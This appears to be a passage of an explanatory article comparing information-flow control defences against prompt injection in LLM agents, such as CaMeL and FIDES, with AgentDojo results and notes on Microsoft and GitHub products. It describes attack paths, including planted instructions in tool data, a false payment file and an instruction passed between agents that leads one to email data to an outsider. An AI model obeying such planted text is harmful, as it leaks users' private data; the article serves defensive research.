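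The interpreter's tracking has gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how a secret can leak through a branch that the program doesn't take. In a simplified version, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if that change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't easily get such code into the plan, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text.

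### FIDES decides what the planner may see

FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which a planning model chooses one action at a time and can react to results. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, the program stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the contents, and the answer goes into a new variable. If neither is enough, it can open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

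In Anna's case, the quarantined model would write the summary and the planner would pass it on without reading it. The planner's context would stay trusted, so the agent could still add an appointment that Anna dictated afterwards.

Some tasks need a little information from untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, and a policy can let the planner act on that answer. An attacker may control the answer, but it carries only one bit. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

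They prove that the labels can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the system's data that differ only in their private parts, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires

g(d₁) = g(d₂) in everything an outsider can see

The agent therefore can't copy private data into a public place by making those calls, but an outsider may still learn something from which calls it makes. Preventing that would mean forbidding almost all public output once the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

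The proof assumes that the user, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not cover a tool server such as Deadbugz, whose own instructions turned malicious.

### How many tasks still get done?

Researchers have tested both designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and attacks planted in the data. Costa and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and measured the share of ordinary tasks completed when there were no attacks.

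| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent halved its mean score, and hiding data in variables recovered only part of the loss. Much of the remaining gap arose because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With the stronger o1 model and without the checks, FIDES scored only 6.3% below the ordinary agent.

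The attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and never against FIDES with checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected these after reading the records. In the cases they rejected across all their agents, the checks had blocked the action, the policy had allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text.

Several later papers tested CaMeL. *Kairos* (2026), *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026) compared it with their own designs, and Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks.

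| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Kairos* | About 40% | Not given here |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw |
| *AgentSys*, GPT-4o-mini | 30% | More than twice as many with no defence |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | 18 of 48 (38%) | About twice as many with CaMeL's policies off |

Attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time in these tests. The researchers all had competing designs, so the low completion rates may partly reflect how they set CaMeL up. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format, because its planner has to write code for the output before seeing it. But the results agree well enough to show that strict policies considerably reduce task completion.

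CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several designers of FIDES, reply that these comparisons overrate the undefended agent, because in practice it often has to ask a person before each serious action. They therefore counted only tasks that an agent could finish without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, 59.1%. Prudentia does better because its planner has access to the policies and can avoid actions that they would block.

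This is a good argument for companies that actually require approval, but it's much weaker for companies that let their agents act freely, because they would be giving up the 84%.

### Labels only get stricter

In an ordinary agent, one untrusted page makes the rest of the run untrusted, and each private document can shorten the list of permitted readers. Reading trusted data afterwards never reverses this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end result *label explosion*, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer help. It suggests estimating how much information from each source an output contains. That would block fewer harmless actions, but the guarantee would no longer be firm, because a wrong estimate could let a leak through.

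*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a blocked agent ways to continue. The agent can request approval for one exact call or send the data through an approved cleaning step. It can also read untrusted material in a temporary copy of itself, which returns only a value from a fixed list, and the original agent keeps its old label. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. These tests used benchmarks other than AgentDojo, so they don't show that APPA would beat FIDES or CaMeL on AgentDojo.

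### When the next step depends on untrusted text

Hiding text from the planner works badly when the planner needs that text to decide what to do, as with a request to complete everything on a to-do list. Costa and colleagues count more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as having this problem, compared with at most 10% of the office and travel tasks. CaMeL has particular trouble with these tasks because it can't add an unforeseen step after seeing a result.

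The loss is partly deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers consider this a worthwhile trade for security.

Prudentia lets the user *endorse* untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. For example, the user can approve a list of ten jobs once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job to the list and the user doesn't notice, the agent will treat that job as the user's own instruction.

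*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model keep using tools after it reads untrusted text, and the labels then restrict what it can do. This is more flexible than a complete ban, but Garby and colleagues report that their agent completed 8 of 21 Slack tasks with the policies on, down from 15 without them. They say that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

Planning everything in advance is harder still for agents that click through web pages and programs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that larger models kept up to 57% of their performance when they planned this way. An attacker could also control which branch of a legitimate plan the agent follows. For example, if the plan is to press one button when a page shows an error and another when it doesn't, an attacker who controls the page can determine which button the agent presses.

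### Wrong labels and misleading text

All of these guarantees depend on correct labels at the start. Anna's calendar counted as trusted in the example, but calendars often contain invitations from strangers. If an invitation included an instruction, the agent would read it as trusted text. A signed credential can help the program choose a label by identifying the signer, but someone still has to decide whether to trust that signer.

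The FIDES test largely avoided this problem. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could arrive with a trusted label. This was a reasonable way to test enforcement, but it doesn't show how often a company would get its labels wrong. Costa and colleagues suggest default labels where nothing better is available. They also say that a system might raise a document's trust label after an injection filter has checked it, but warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantee.

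Content can be correctly labeled and still be false. Text in an email could cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver it because the planner made no forbidden call. A stricter policy could require the summary itself to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of an ordinary web page.

Garby and colleagues found the same limit with Randori, an agent built on a small programming language whose security properties they proved in the Lean proof checker. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Randori had endorsed the file because the task required it. Turning endorsement off blocked the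 attack but also prevented the agent from paying genuine bills described in files.

The tracking may not account for all of that low attack rate. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that an ordinary plan for the task would never use. An agent that plans before reading the data resists most of those attacks without any labels, so the other 47 combinations are a better test of the tracking.

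### Passing labels from one agent to another

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without extra policies, and asked it to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants. A database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted but copied it into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner added a step to send the email.

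The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving planner reads the instructions, while the data arrives in variables with its labels intact. In tests of five models with 949 attacked tasks each, the mean attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the extra protection reduced performance by 3.2 percentage points on average.

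The fix matters more than the drop from 0.2% to 0% suggests, because the benchmark used fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew about the gap between agents could target it.

### Labels in products

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads a malicious bug report and then opens a file of secrets. When the agent tries to post the secrets in a public comment, the framework blocks the call because its context now contains private data. Developers can instead have the framework ask a person to approve the call, but then the protection depends on that person saying no.

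If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public by default, which is an important weakness in the release. Treating unlabelled output as untrusted would be safer but would block more calls. Microsoft has asked developers which default they prefer.

GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results, and GitHub's command-line coding agent has experimental support for checking them. The server labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. But an employee can paste a stranger's text into a private repository, and the server would then label it as trusted. The coding agent's checks also don't yet cover every tool or other MCP servers.

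### Compared with detection

Unlike an injection filter, a correctly enforced label policy doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction. Allowlists share this advantage, but labels also let the rules depend on what the agent has read. For example, an agent could browse freely until it opened something private.

A company can put a filter in front of an existing agent fairly easily, but information-flow control requires changes throughout the system. Every data source needs labels, every tool needs a policy, and the program has to carry the labels through each step. To add a new tool server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes on its labels, and choose or write a policy. The work is easiest to justify for an agent with a few fixed tools and access to valuable data.

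Label checks are also a poor way to identify attackers. Most blocked calls will probably come from ordinary tasks that conflict with a policy, as in the AgentDojo tests without attacks. A company that wants to find and report attackers would still need a detector to examine the text behind the blocked calls.
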